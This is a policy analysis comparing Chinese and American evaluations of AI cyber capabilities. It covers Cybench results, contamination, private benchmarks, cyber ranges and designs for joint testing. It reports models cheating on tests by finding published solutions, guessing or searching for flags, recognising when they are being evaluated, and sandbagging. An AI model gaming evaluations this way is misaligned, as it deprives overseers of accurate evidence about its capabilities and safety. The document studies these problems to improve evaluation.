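The table applies the same rule to CAISI's results. The last column roughly illustrates what might have happened under the Shanghai set-up. It assumes every model would have lost 10.5 points of success, as R1-0528 did.

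| Model | Success rate (CAISI) | Safety score | Safety score with 10.5 points less success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 0.645 | 0.75 (the actual Shanghai result) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 0.60 | 0.705 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 0.60 | 0.705 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% | 0.531 | 0.636 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 49.5% | 0.505 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 0.265 | 0.37 |

By CAISI's figures, three models are past the warning line and two Chinese models are exactly on it. With the assumed loss, only GPT-5 would trigger the warning, and Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss no longer would, although the models and tasks are the same. The last column is not a prediction, because the loss might well differ between models.

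The two scores for R1-0528 differ, but both are on the safe side of the line, so the verdict is the same. Opus 4 is the more troubling case. Of the three models past the line, only Opus 4 was available before the Shanghai team finished testing, and the team did not include it. The team's finding that no model reached the warning level was accurate for the models and set-up it used, but by CAISI's measurements it did not hold for all the leading models of July 2025.

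Running each task only once adds to the uncertainty. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task should be well past the line, but it would still have about a 13% chance of solving 16 or fewer in a single pass and not triggering the warning. Averaging five passes would make such a miss very unlikely.

A threshold of this kind needs to specify how to run the test as well as the score that counts, because even the number of tasks varies. The Shanghai team used all 40, while Anthropic uses 35. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the costs of security agents, used 39 and ran each three times. If the omitted tasks are unusually hard, a model could cross the threshold on one version and not on another.

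### Finding the answers online

High scores can be misleading too. Competition players often publish write-ups of their solutions, and a model with internet access can find these during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from training contamination, where the test material was in the model's training data. Solution contamination can occur without training contamination, for instance if a write-up was published after the model's training ended.

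Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations to find out how often models had cheated. Three language models read each log alongside the intended solution and scored it for signs of cheating. People then checked the cases where cheating appeared to have succeeded. On Cybench, the review found that GPT-5 had used an online solution three times and OpenAI's o3 once. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters the flag would begin with, and submitted the result.

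These successes made up at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. If all three GPT-5 cases came from the runs behind its published score, removing them would lower the score from 73.5% to no less than 72%. The review found no such case for R1-0528, so solution contamination does not seem to explain why CAISI scored that model higher than the Shanghai team did.

Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating. Without an instruction against it, 21 of their 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of the 210 successful attempts (37.1%) involved cheating. The exception, R1-0528, did not cheat under any prompt. Their models were mostly newer than CAISI's and had dedicated web search tools. The researchers also defined cheating more broadly, counting a search that included the competition's name even if it turned up nothing useful, so a write-up may not have helped in some of the 78 successes.

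Excluding every success that involved cheating lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. That drop probably overstates how much the models depended on cheating. When a second prompt told models to solve the tasks legitimately, 21 models with valid results solved 36.0% of them without cheating, compared with 42.4% for the same models without that instruction and with cheating counted. By this comparison, cheating added about six points to the average score, not 15. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently had little need of the write-ups, since it passed 19 tasks without the instruction, 11 of them with some cheating, and solved 20 cleanly when told not to cheat.

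The effect may be larger on other tests. *CTFusion* (2026), a study of hacking competitions as tests for AI agents, also tested an instruction against cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the success rate fell by 29% in relative terms. *CTFusion* treats web search as normal, since human players look up techniques all the time, and counts it as cheating only when a model relies on an existing write-up of the task.

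The Shanghai team gave its models unrestricted internet access, and its account of the Cybench runs does not mention checking for write-ups. Most of the tasks that models solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, but models also solved two that had taken 42 and 132 minutes. The lab suggests that leading models may be starting to get past their earlier limits. That could be right, but a model that found a write-up would produce the same result, and only the transcripts could show whether that happened.

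### Faults that other evaluators could inherit

Write-ups are a problem for everyone who uses Cybench, but how much they affect a score depends on the set-up, because an evaluator can restrict internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI had not told models not to look up Cybench solutions. CAISI has since clarified its prompts. For cyber tests, it now lets models install software and visit a list of approved websites.

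CAISI chose not to cut off the internet completely because models used it legitimately, for example to consult documentation or a public database of factorised numbers that helps with some cryptography tasks. A total ban could make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. Prompts alone don't fully solve the problem either. When dreadnode used its strictest instruction, a threat of automatic failure, cases of web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but cases of searching the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20.

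CAISI also found that models had discovered a flag in a configuration file they were not supposed to read. Its account does not make clear whether the file was part of the public release or of CAISI's own installation. If the leak was in the public release or the Inspect version of the test, the Shanghai team's copy could have had it too.

Every model in the relevant part of the review tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but the guesses never worked. With a limit of three submissions, a model could use them all on guesses and fail before it had finished working on the problem. Guessing could therefore lower scores in Shanghai but have little effect on scores from an evaluator that set no such limit.

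The failed guesses are also weak evidence against training contamination, since some should have been right if the models had memorised many of the flags. The models could still have learned the methods from write-ups in their training data, and blocking the internet during the test wouldn't prevent that. Cybench also published its code and full details of its own runs, which newer models could learn from. Contamination is the fault that Chinese and American evaluators are most likely to share, because it is in the model before either starts testing, and it would make both overestimate the danger.

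### A test that the best models have nearly finished

Cybench is now of little use for distinguishing between the strongest models, and Anthropic considers it saturated. Scores for Anthropic's models rose from 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and, after rounding, 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview also reports 100%. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Mythos was the first model to complete every task.

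Even saturation depends partly on the set-up. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 30 times on each of 35 tasks and reported a near-perfect score. In dreadnode's single runs, it passed 17 to 20 of the 23 medium tasks, depending on the prompt, and only 12 to 17 without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues fairly criticise Anthropic for reporting its score without an audit for cheating, but their own results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the strongest models can solve most of these tasks without cheating. The 30-minute limit may also have lowered Opus 4.6's scores.

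CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Cybench as a historical benchmark and no longer includes it among the main results. CAISI now relies on newer and harder hacking tests. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 without using Cybench (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shanghai AI Lab has also moved most of its attention to its own test, PACEbench.

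CAISI still includes old Cybench scores in the statistical model behind its charts of how American and Chinese AI abilities have changed over time. If weak elicitation made an older AI model look less capable than it was, the error could remain in the trend line long after evaluators stopped running the test.

The 0.6 warning line has become outdated even faster. A model that solves nearly every task has a safety score close to zero, so the line puts Opus 4.6 and Mythos in the same category as Opus 4, which solved fewer than half the tasks when CAISI tested it. An evaluator that kept using the line would no longer miss the strongest models, but couldn't use it to tell which of them was the most dangerous.

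### Different scores from dependent checks

The two evaluators used the same test and got different results, 25.0% and 35.5%, so their errors are evidently not identical. Their checks may still not be independent, because the gap doesn't show whether each finds dangers that the other misses.

Suppose CAISI's set-up misses 10% of dangerous models, and the Shanghai set-up misses all of those and another 20% because it stops too soon. The two teams would disagree about one dangerous model in five, but both would miss the same 10%, as many as CAISI would miss alone. If their errors were independent, with the same individual miss rates of 10% and 30%, both would miss only 3%.

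The evidence on R1-0528 fits the first pattern better, though one model cannot prove it. The Shanghai team allowed short runs and made a single pass, and both choices make it easier to miss an ability. Nothing in its set-up looks likely to reveal a skill that CAISI's would have missed. Shanghai AI Lab has published a chart of which tasks each model solved, so a good check would be to compare the results task by task. R1-0528 solved 10 tasks in Shanghai. If it also solved all 10 in CAISI's runs, the weaker set-up added nothing. If it failed several of them in every CAISI run, the Shanghai team found something new, and the difference between the set-ups would be worth keeping.

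## Results on tests kept out of public view

Two evaluators who compare their Cybench scores can find differences in how they ran the test, but they learn little about faults in the tasks themselves. They can look for such faults by giving the same models a held-out test, whose tasks the models cannot have seen in training. A model may nearly match a leading rival on a public test but fall well behind on a similar held-out one. If both tests measure the same skill, the extra gap is an estimate of how much the public score overstates the model's skill, an error that all users of the public test share.

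The most familiar cause is training contamination. It can happen without the developer cheating, because public tasks and their solutions circulate online and training data comes largely from the web. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks unaided and has memorised a fifth of them will score 68%, because it gets that fifth right and 60% of the rest. More careful testing won't remove the extra eight points.

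### Two Chinese models on a private programming test

In May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Based on the benchmark results that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI judged V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own assessment at launch was more modest and consistent with a lag of three to six months, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

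Only two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language and CAISI checks the result against hidden test cases. The other was the semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, so these two tests account for about 30% of V4's overall result.

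The bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified is a rough public counterpart to PortBench. V4 scored 74% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, a gap of five points. On PortBench they scored 44% and 60%, a gap of 16 points. A point means more near the top of the scale, and converting the scores to odds adjusts for this. Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.3 times V4's on the public test and 1.9 times V4's on the private one. If the ratio had been 1.9 on both tests, V4 would have scored about 66% on SWE-bench Verified, so its public score may be about eight points too high.

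That estimate is uncertain. PortBench gives partial credit, so odds are only an approximation. Based on the standard errors that CAISI published in July for V4 and the similar Opus 4.8, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two gaps about one time in seven.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, showed a similar pattern. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement over a Chinese model that could match models like Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In July, CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

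### Contamination or harder tasks

The table combines results from CAISI's two reports.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% |
| Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% |

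GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model, scores almost the same as V4 on both tests. With GPT-5.4 mini as the comparison instead of Opus 4.6, V4's PortBench result would predict about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than it got, so its public score no longer looks inflated. The result for GLM-5.2 depends just as much on the comparison model. Its public score looks inflated next to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about the same odds ratio on both tests.

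A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that PortBench is harder and separates models better. Two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, are only two points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 18 apart on PortBench. All seven models could still be contaminated. To measure contamination properly, evaluators would need a matched test of new bugs selected in the same way as the public ones, so that the only difference was whether the models could have seen them.

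Whether V4 had memorised some answers or the tasks were too easy to separate it from Opus 4.6, a Chinese and a Western evaluator who both used SWE-bench Verified would put the two models closer together than PortBench does. Both evaluators could then raise the same false alarm about how near V4 was to the most capable models. But these benchmarks test programming, so the results do not show how much contamination inflates scores on WMDP or Cybench. CAISI also has private tests on dangerous biology and hacking requests, but they measure whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are correct.

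The way CAISI ran the tests could also explain part of the gap. It used a standard agent from Inspect for both programming tests, with a limit of 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. A model that worked badly with this agent could lose more marks on one test than on the other. CAISI checked its installation of V4 by reproducing DeepSeek's score on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was working normally, but little evidence of how well it worked with the agent, since GPQA requires only an answer.

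PortBench may also be less private for some developers than for others. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but used cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it had to send the tasks to outside computers. In principle, a provider could keep the tasks and train on them, which would widen the measured gap in America's favour.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of tests

Some of the difference between developers' and governments' rankings is unrelated to secrecy. CTF-Archive, which CAISI built from 285 difficult hacking exercises, is public. V4 scored an estimated 32% on it, based on a subset of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 scored 46%. DeepSeek's report did not include this test, but anyone could have run it and found V4's weakness without access to private material.

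Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a stronger example. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model earns marks for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 got 32.2% of the marks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

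GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in that comparison, three points more than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier. Changes in set-up can evidently move these scores a little, but a three-point change would leave most of Kimi K3's 44-point deficit unexplained.

The Decoder suggests another cause. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so outputs collected this way would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little about attacks. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 could be weak at writing exploits despite its high scores on general tests. An evaluator who inferred its hacking ability from those tests would raise a false alarm even though the scores were accurate.

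Governments choose their tests too, and CAISI belongs to a department with an interest in American companies doing well. CAISI also publishes scores for how often models' answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Answers from the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores measure political content rather than danger, and a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the same political concerns influence CAISI's ranking of models' abilities. Outsiders can't check this on PortBench because its tasks are private.

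Several facts count against deliberate bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4's results. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores by 5–10%, which an evaluator trying to make the model look bad would have left out. Like CAISI, the British institute found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was comparable to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This agreement supports CAISI's result, though the two institutes work together and their governments are allies.

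### What single exercises leave unmeasured

By early 2025, the British institute AISI had concluded that hacking exercises were not enough. In a talk that February, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises and then began building its own simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. He considered the exercises unrealistic and too simple, and they gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor a system. Unlike a CTF player, an intruder in a company's network has to find the weak machine, steal passwords from it, work out where they are useful and recover from dead ends.

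One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, so long that the software has to condense the model's record of its work during the run.

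Long chains magnify small differences in reliability. If a model had one try at each of the 32 steps and a 95% chance of success at each, it would complete the attack 19% of the time. A model with a 99% chance at each step would complete it 72% of the time, yet the two would score nearly the same on a set of single exercises. Real agents can retry failed steps, so their results won't match this calculation exactly, but it shows how two evaluators using a nearly saturated CTF test could miss the same large increase in danger.

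In July 2026, AISI compared the two approaches directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the 70 were at expert level. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On the network, The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models at hacking even when it came out.

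Both Chinese models therefore looked closer to the frontier on the narrow tasks than on the network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the knowledge to perform a step or because it had lost track of its plan. AISI made no special effort to adapt its set-up to the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

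Price also complicates the comparison. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' prices, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro occasionally succeeded, and a test with few runs can easily miss occasional success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator who ran it five times would have a 59% chance of never seeing it succeed.

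### A network with no planted route

Like CTF tasks, The Last Ones has an attack path built in by its designers, so it can reveal only the kinds of attack they thought of. AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no intentional way in. Its aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to find out whether a model can discover its own route through a network whose design had passed a security review. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

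OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model had completed The Last Ones for the first time in April.

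Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The result may therefore exaggerate what someone using the public version could do to a well-defended company, but it is still strong evidence of an ability that isolated exercises do not measure. Cybench could not have separated these models, since weaker ones already solve nearly all of it.

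Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar difference between isolated and connected tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in private tests, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once but averaged a 59% success rate at carrying out full attacks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since solving a task once is easier than solving it reliably. The full attacks were more useful for tracking progress, because the average success rate on them rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

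Zero Energy also shows that a private test can quickly stop being useful. One model failed it completely, but the next two had no trouble with it, although they could not have memorised a solution. AISI expects to test models from other companies on it. Nobody has published a result for a Chinese model on Zero Energy, so it cannot yet show whether CTF scores hide the same ability in both countries' models.

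### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model tries equally hard and behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, challenged this in June 2026. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or its continued operation, and measured evaluation awareness, meaning whether the model recognised that it was in a test. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 at 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier.

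Accounts of these figures differ. The Next Web describes 60% as the share of cases in which Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and changed its response. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk by the laboratory's founder, describes it as the share in which the model showed awareness of the test. The announcement adds that DeepSeek's model recognised the fictional scenario in its written reasoning despite its low score. A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so the percentages alone do not show how much more safely the models acted.

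If recognising a test does make a model behave better, different evaluators could all miss the same problem. Safety researchers publish their scenarios and other people discuss them online, so a new model may have read a great deal about what such tests look like, whoever evaluates it. Neo Research was testing Chinese models with a scenario written in America, and a Chinese laboratory that used the same scenario could get the same reassuring result. Tests of ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Both problems make a model look safer than it is, whereas memorised answers make it look more capable than it is.

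Research is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. But when researchers inserted or deleted such remarks in the reasoning of open models, the models' answers changed little. The paper also cites evidence that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it act more safely even if it never mentions a test. Evaluators would then miss the effect if they searched the model's written reasoning for suspicion.

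Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from recognising their exact wording, but the model may still recognise the style of a test, such as an obviously artificial situation or a row of multiple-choice options. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether apparent awareness of being tested is often just a reaction to format. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. If models recognise tests by their format, two evaluators with separate private questions in the same familiar style could still be misled together.

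*SayDo* (2026), a new test of AI-controlled robots, provides some evidence that novelty does not fully prevent models from suspecting a test. Models given hazardous tasks suspected an evaluation in 19% of the single-reply cases where their reasoning was visible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion, and it acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and refusal. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one case, a model considered refusing to pour something, but poured it after deciding that this was probably the test's intended response.

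Suspicion was less common, at 6%, when the models controlled the robot step by step and saw the result of each action. Longer and more realistic tests may therefore be harder to recognise, although models working step by step may have had less reason to remark on their situation.

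## Arguments for common tests, for separate tests and for combining them

If the same tasks can mislead two evaluators, one remedy is for each to write its own. But evaluators with no tests in common lose an easy way to check each other's work. Most public proposals for international cooperation lean towards common tests, while Shanghai AI Lab, CAISI and the British institute have all been building their own.

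### The case for common tests

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that rivals can cooperate on some safety research, including risk evaluation, while giving up little competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The text came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

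Chinese experts played a large part in it. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the steering committee, and the contributors included staff from CAICT, Alibaba and Huawei. They all took part as individuals, so the text does not commit the Chinese government to anything. A member of the British institute also contributed, but the contributor list includes nobody from CAISI.

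Common tests make results comparable. The gap between the Shanghai and CAISI scores for R1-0528 was informative only because both teams had run Cybench. If each had used its own exercises, readers would probably have attributed the gap to the tests. Evaluators also have to publish enough detail for others to reproduce a result. Casper and Mindermann want them to document the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria, as well as the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.

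Common tests also let one country check another's claims without learning its secrets. An American evaluator who doubts a Chinese developer's score needs access to the model and the public tasks, but not the training data. Smaller institutes benefit too, since anyone can download WMDP but few could assemble the consortium that helped write it. Because the test items are public, O'Brien and colleagues could find the 405 that models answered without seeing the question, and other evaluators can now leave them out.

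Tse and colleagues also want some standardisation. They recommend standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance for open models that match the most capable closed ones, with the addition of a third-party audit for models that surpass them. They add that most evaluations do not systematically compare an open model with the tools attackers already have, which makes it hard to tell how much danger its release would add. A common set of comparison models would help with this.

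One weakness of the aviation analogy is that AI evaluators rarely get feedback as clear as a crash provides. After a crash, investigators can often work out which check failed, and every manufacturer can learn from it. A mistake in a common AI test could last much longer. Reproducing a score cannot reveal a gap in the test, and people who examine a public test are better at finding faults in its questions than at noticing missing ones.

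### The case for separate tests

Casper and Mindermann also favour variety because the worst behaviour an evaluator finds in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate danger. The highest of several results from different methods will therefore often be closer to the truth than the average. For R1-0528, averaging in dreadnode's near-zero hacking score would have made the model look much weaker than CAISI found. But the highest score may also be the one most inflated by cheating or memorised answers, so someone would still need to check the logs.

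Teams with different starting points may also look for different dangers, which is partly why Tong and colleagues wrote much of their own material. A team working in Chinese might find dangerous answers that English questions don't elicit, and Casper and Mindermann list multilingual safety benchmarks among what researchers still need to develop. In theory, using different methods can make teams much less likely to miss the same dangers, provided each method is reasonably good.

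A separate test can also stay secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks and for models to recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Casper and Mindermann cite the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaved as its developer intended.

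The report by Bengio and colleagues lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated experts to advise on it. The experts gave only technical feedback and the report makes no policy recommendations, so neither government has endorsed its view of testing.

Secrecy is also unavoidable for tasks that are dangerous in themselves, such as any that covered the sensitive biology missing from WMDP.

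The main objection to private tests is that outsiders cannot audit them. If CAISI announced that a Chinese model had passed a private test of weapons knowledge, the Chinese government could not check the answer key and might suspect a political motive. The US government would have the same problem with a private Chinese test. If both sides kept their tests secret, no one could measure how correlated the two tests' errors were.

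Advocates of common tests and of separate tests disagree largely because they focus on different errors. Common tests help expose poor execution and repair faulty questions, while separate tests protect better against contamination and gaps in coverage. An evaluator worried about both kinds of error has reason to combine the two types of test.

### Joint exercises without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, has already run several joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

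The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

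The institutes wanted to align their approaches to testing agents. A shared approach should reduce errors in execution, but any flaw in it will affect every institute that adopts it. The institutes could limit this problem by having one or two members run the same tasks with a different harness.

South Korea and Singapore have also run a two-country test of whether agents could handle customer service and office tasks without leaking sensitive data, which Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes. Automated and human graders do not always agree on such tasks, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* gives differing opinions about a task and its context as a reason. Chinese and American graders might disagree even more, for example about whether an answer on industrial chemistry would help an attacker.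 Using a single model judge would remove the disagreement from the results without settling who was right.

The Australian and British governments list neither China nor the United States as a participant in these exercises. The exercises therefore show that institutes from friendly countries can organise joint tests, but they provide little evidence about whether the two main rivals could do so.

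### A public core with separate private sets

In one combined design, the two sides would agree on a small public core of perhaps 40 tasks, and each would keep a larger private set. They would run the core on the same models under a written protocol and publish the logs. If their core scores differed, they would look for a difference in set-up before interpreting the private results. A warning from either side's private tests would be enough to prompt further investigation.

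The core would expose poor execution, and the private sets could cover dangers that the core omits. In the earlier example of a shared gap, the gap hid 15% of dangerous models from both evaluators, who jointly missed 15.3%. Suppose that each now adds a private test that catches half of the hidden models:

- if the two private tests miss models independently, the joint miss rate falls to about 4%;
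- if they miss exactly the same models, it falls only to about 8%.

The second result is more likely if both teams base their private tasks on the same threat analysis. To reduce this risk, one team could start from published accounts of attacks and the other from interviews with specialists, without sharing what they find.

Shanghai AI Lab already has something like this arrangement for hacking, with Cybench as the public test and PACEbench as its own. But the strongest models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so a new core would need harder tasks. Most of the work would be writing and maintaining two private sets. The security risk is low as long as the core leaves out sensitive material. Developers could train on the core, so evaluators should use it to compare set-ups and not to clear models as safe.

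### Exchanging results but not tasks

Evaluators could also keep all their tasks private and exchange only results. They would first agree on which models to test and by what date. Before seeing the other side's results, each side would publish a cryptographic hash of its own results file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. They would then exchange the files, and if only one side had found a danger, the other would look again.

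This would correct some errors that only one side had made. It wouldn't reveal a danger both had missed, and it would give only a rough idea of how similar the tests were. With 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. Even a precise correlation would be hard to interpret, because capable models tend to do well on most tests. The teams would learn more from models that did unexpectedly well on one side's test and badly on the other's.

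Chinese and Western evaluators should exchange scores as well as verdicts. Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, distinguishes "yellow lines" (early warnings) from "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes). Tse and colleagues adapt these lines for open models and argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level if anyone can download and modify the model. A Chinese evaluator of an open model and an American evaluator of a closed one could therefore reasonably reach different verdicts from the same score.

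Exchanging results would cost less than the other designs. The main security risks are that each government would learn from detailed results which threats its rival was testing for, and that attackers could learn from a leak which models to use. Reporting only broad categories would reduce both risks but make it harder to find out why two results differed.

### A neutral body that holds the tasks

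A third party could run private tests for both sides. Casper and Mindermann describe an ideal arrangement that would be "double-blind": the evaluator could not directly access the model's parameters, and the developer could not find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran. For a Chinese and American version, the steps might be:

1. Each government sends its tasks to the neutral body in encrypted form.
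2. Specialists at the body check the wording and the answer keys.
3. The developer installs the model on a secure computer that the body controls.
4. The body runs both sets of tasks and reports the scores separately.
5. The body deletes the model and its copies of the outputs, apart from a protected record for audits.

This would make contamination less likely and let someone other than the author audit the private tasks. Casper and Mindermann think secure infrastructure of this kind is possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each test requires and build efficient systems. They also note a gap between what is possible and what evaluators use.

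A neutral body could introduce a new shared error, because both sets of results would depend on its harness. If it gave models too little time, both governments would get scores that were too low. Each government should therefore run some of its own tasks independently and compare the scores. The two sets should also be reported separately, because a merged set would be a new common test whose gaps affected everyone.

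The body would be expensive because it would need secure buildings and specialists whom both governments trusted. Keeping valuable models and dangerous biology questions in the same place would also make it an attractive target for theft. Singapore is a plausible host because it has already brought Chinese and Western experts together, but either government might refuse to send its most sensitive tasks to another country.

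### Testing each other's models

Under a model swap, each country's developers would give the other country's evaluators access to their models before release. The evaluators would use their own tasks and tools, then report to both governments. This would preserve the differences between their methods and reduce dependence on developers' tests of their own models. It would not correct a mistaken assumption that both sides had taken from the same threat analysis.

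A swap would improve access more for Chinese evaluators than for American ones, while American companies would take on much of the new security risk. CAISI can already test open Chinese models on its own servers, but Chinese evaluators of closed American models can normally use only the public versions and must reveal their questions to the developers.

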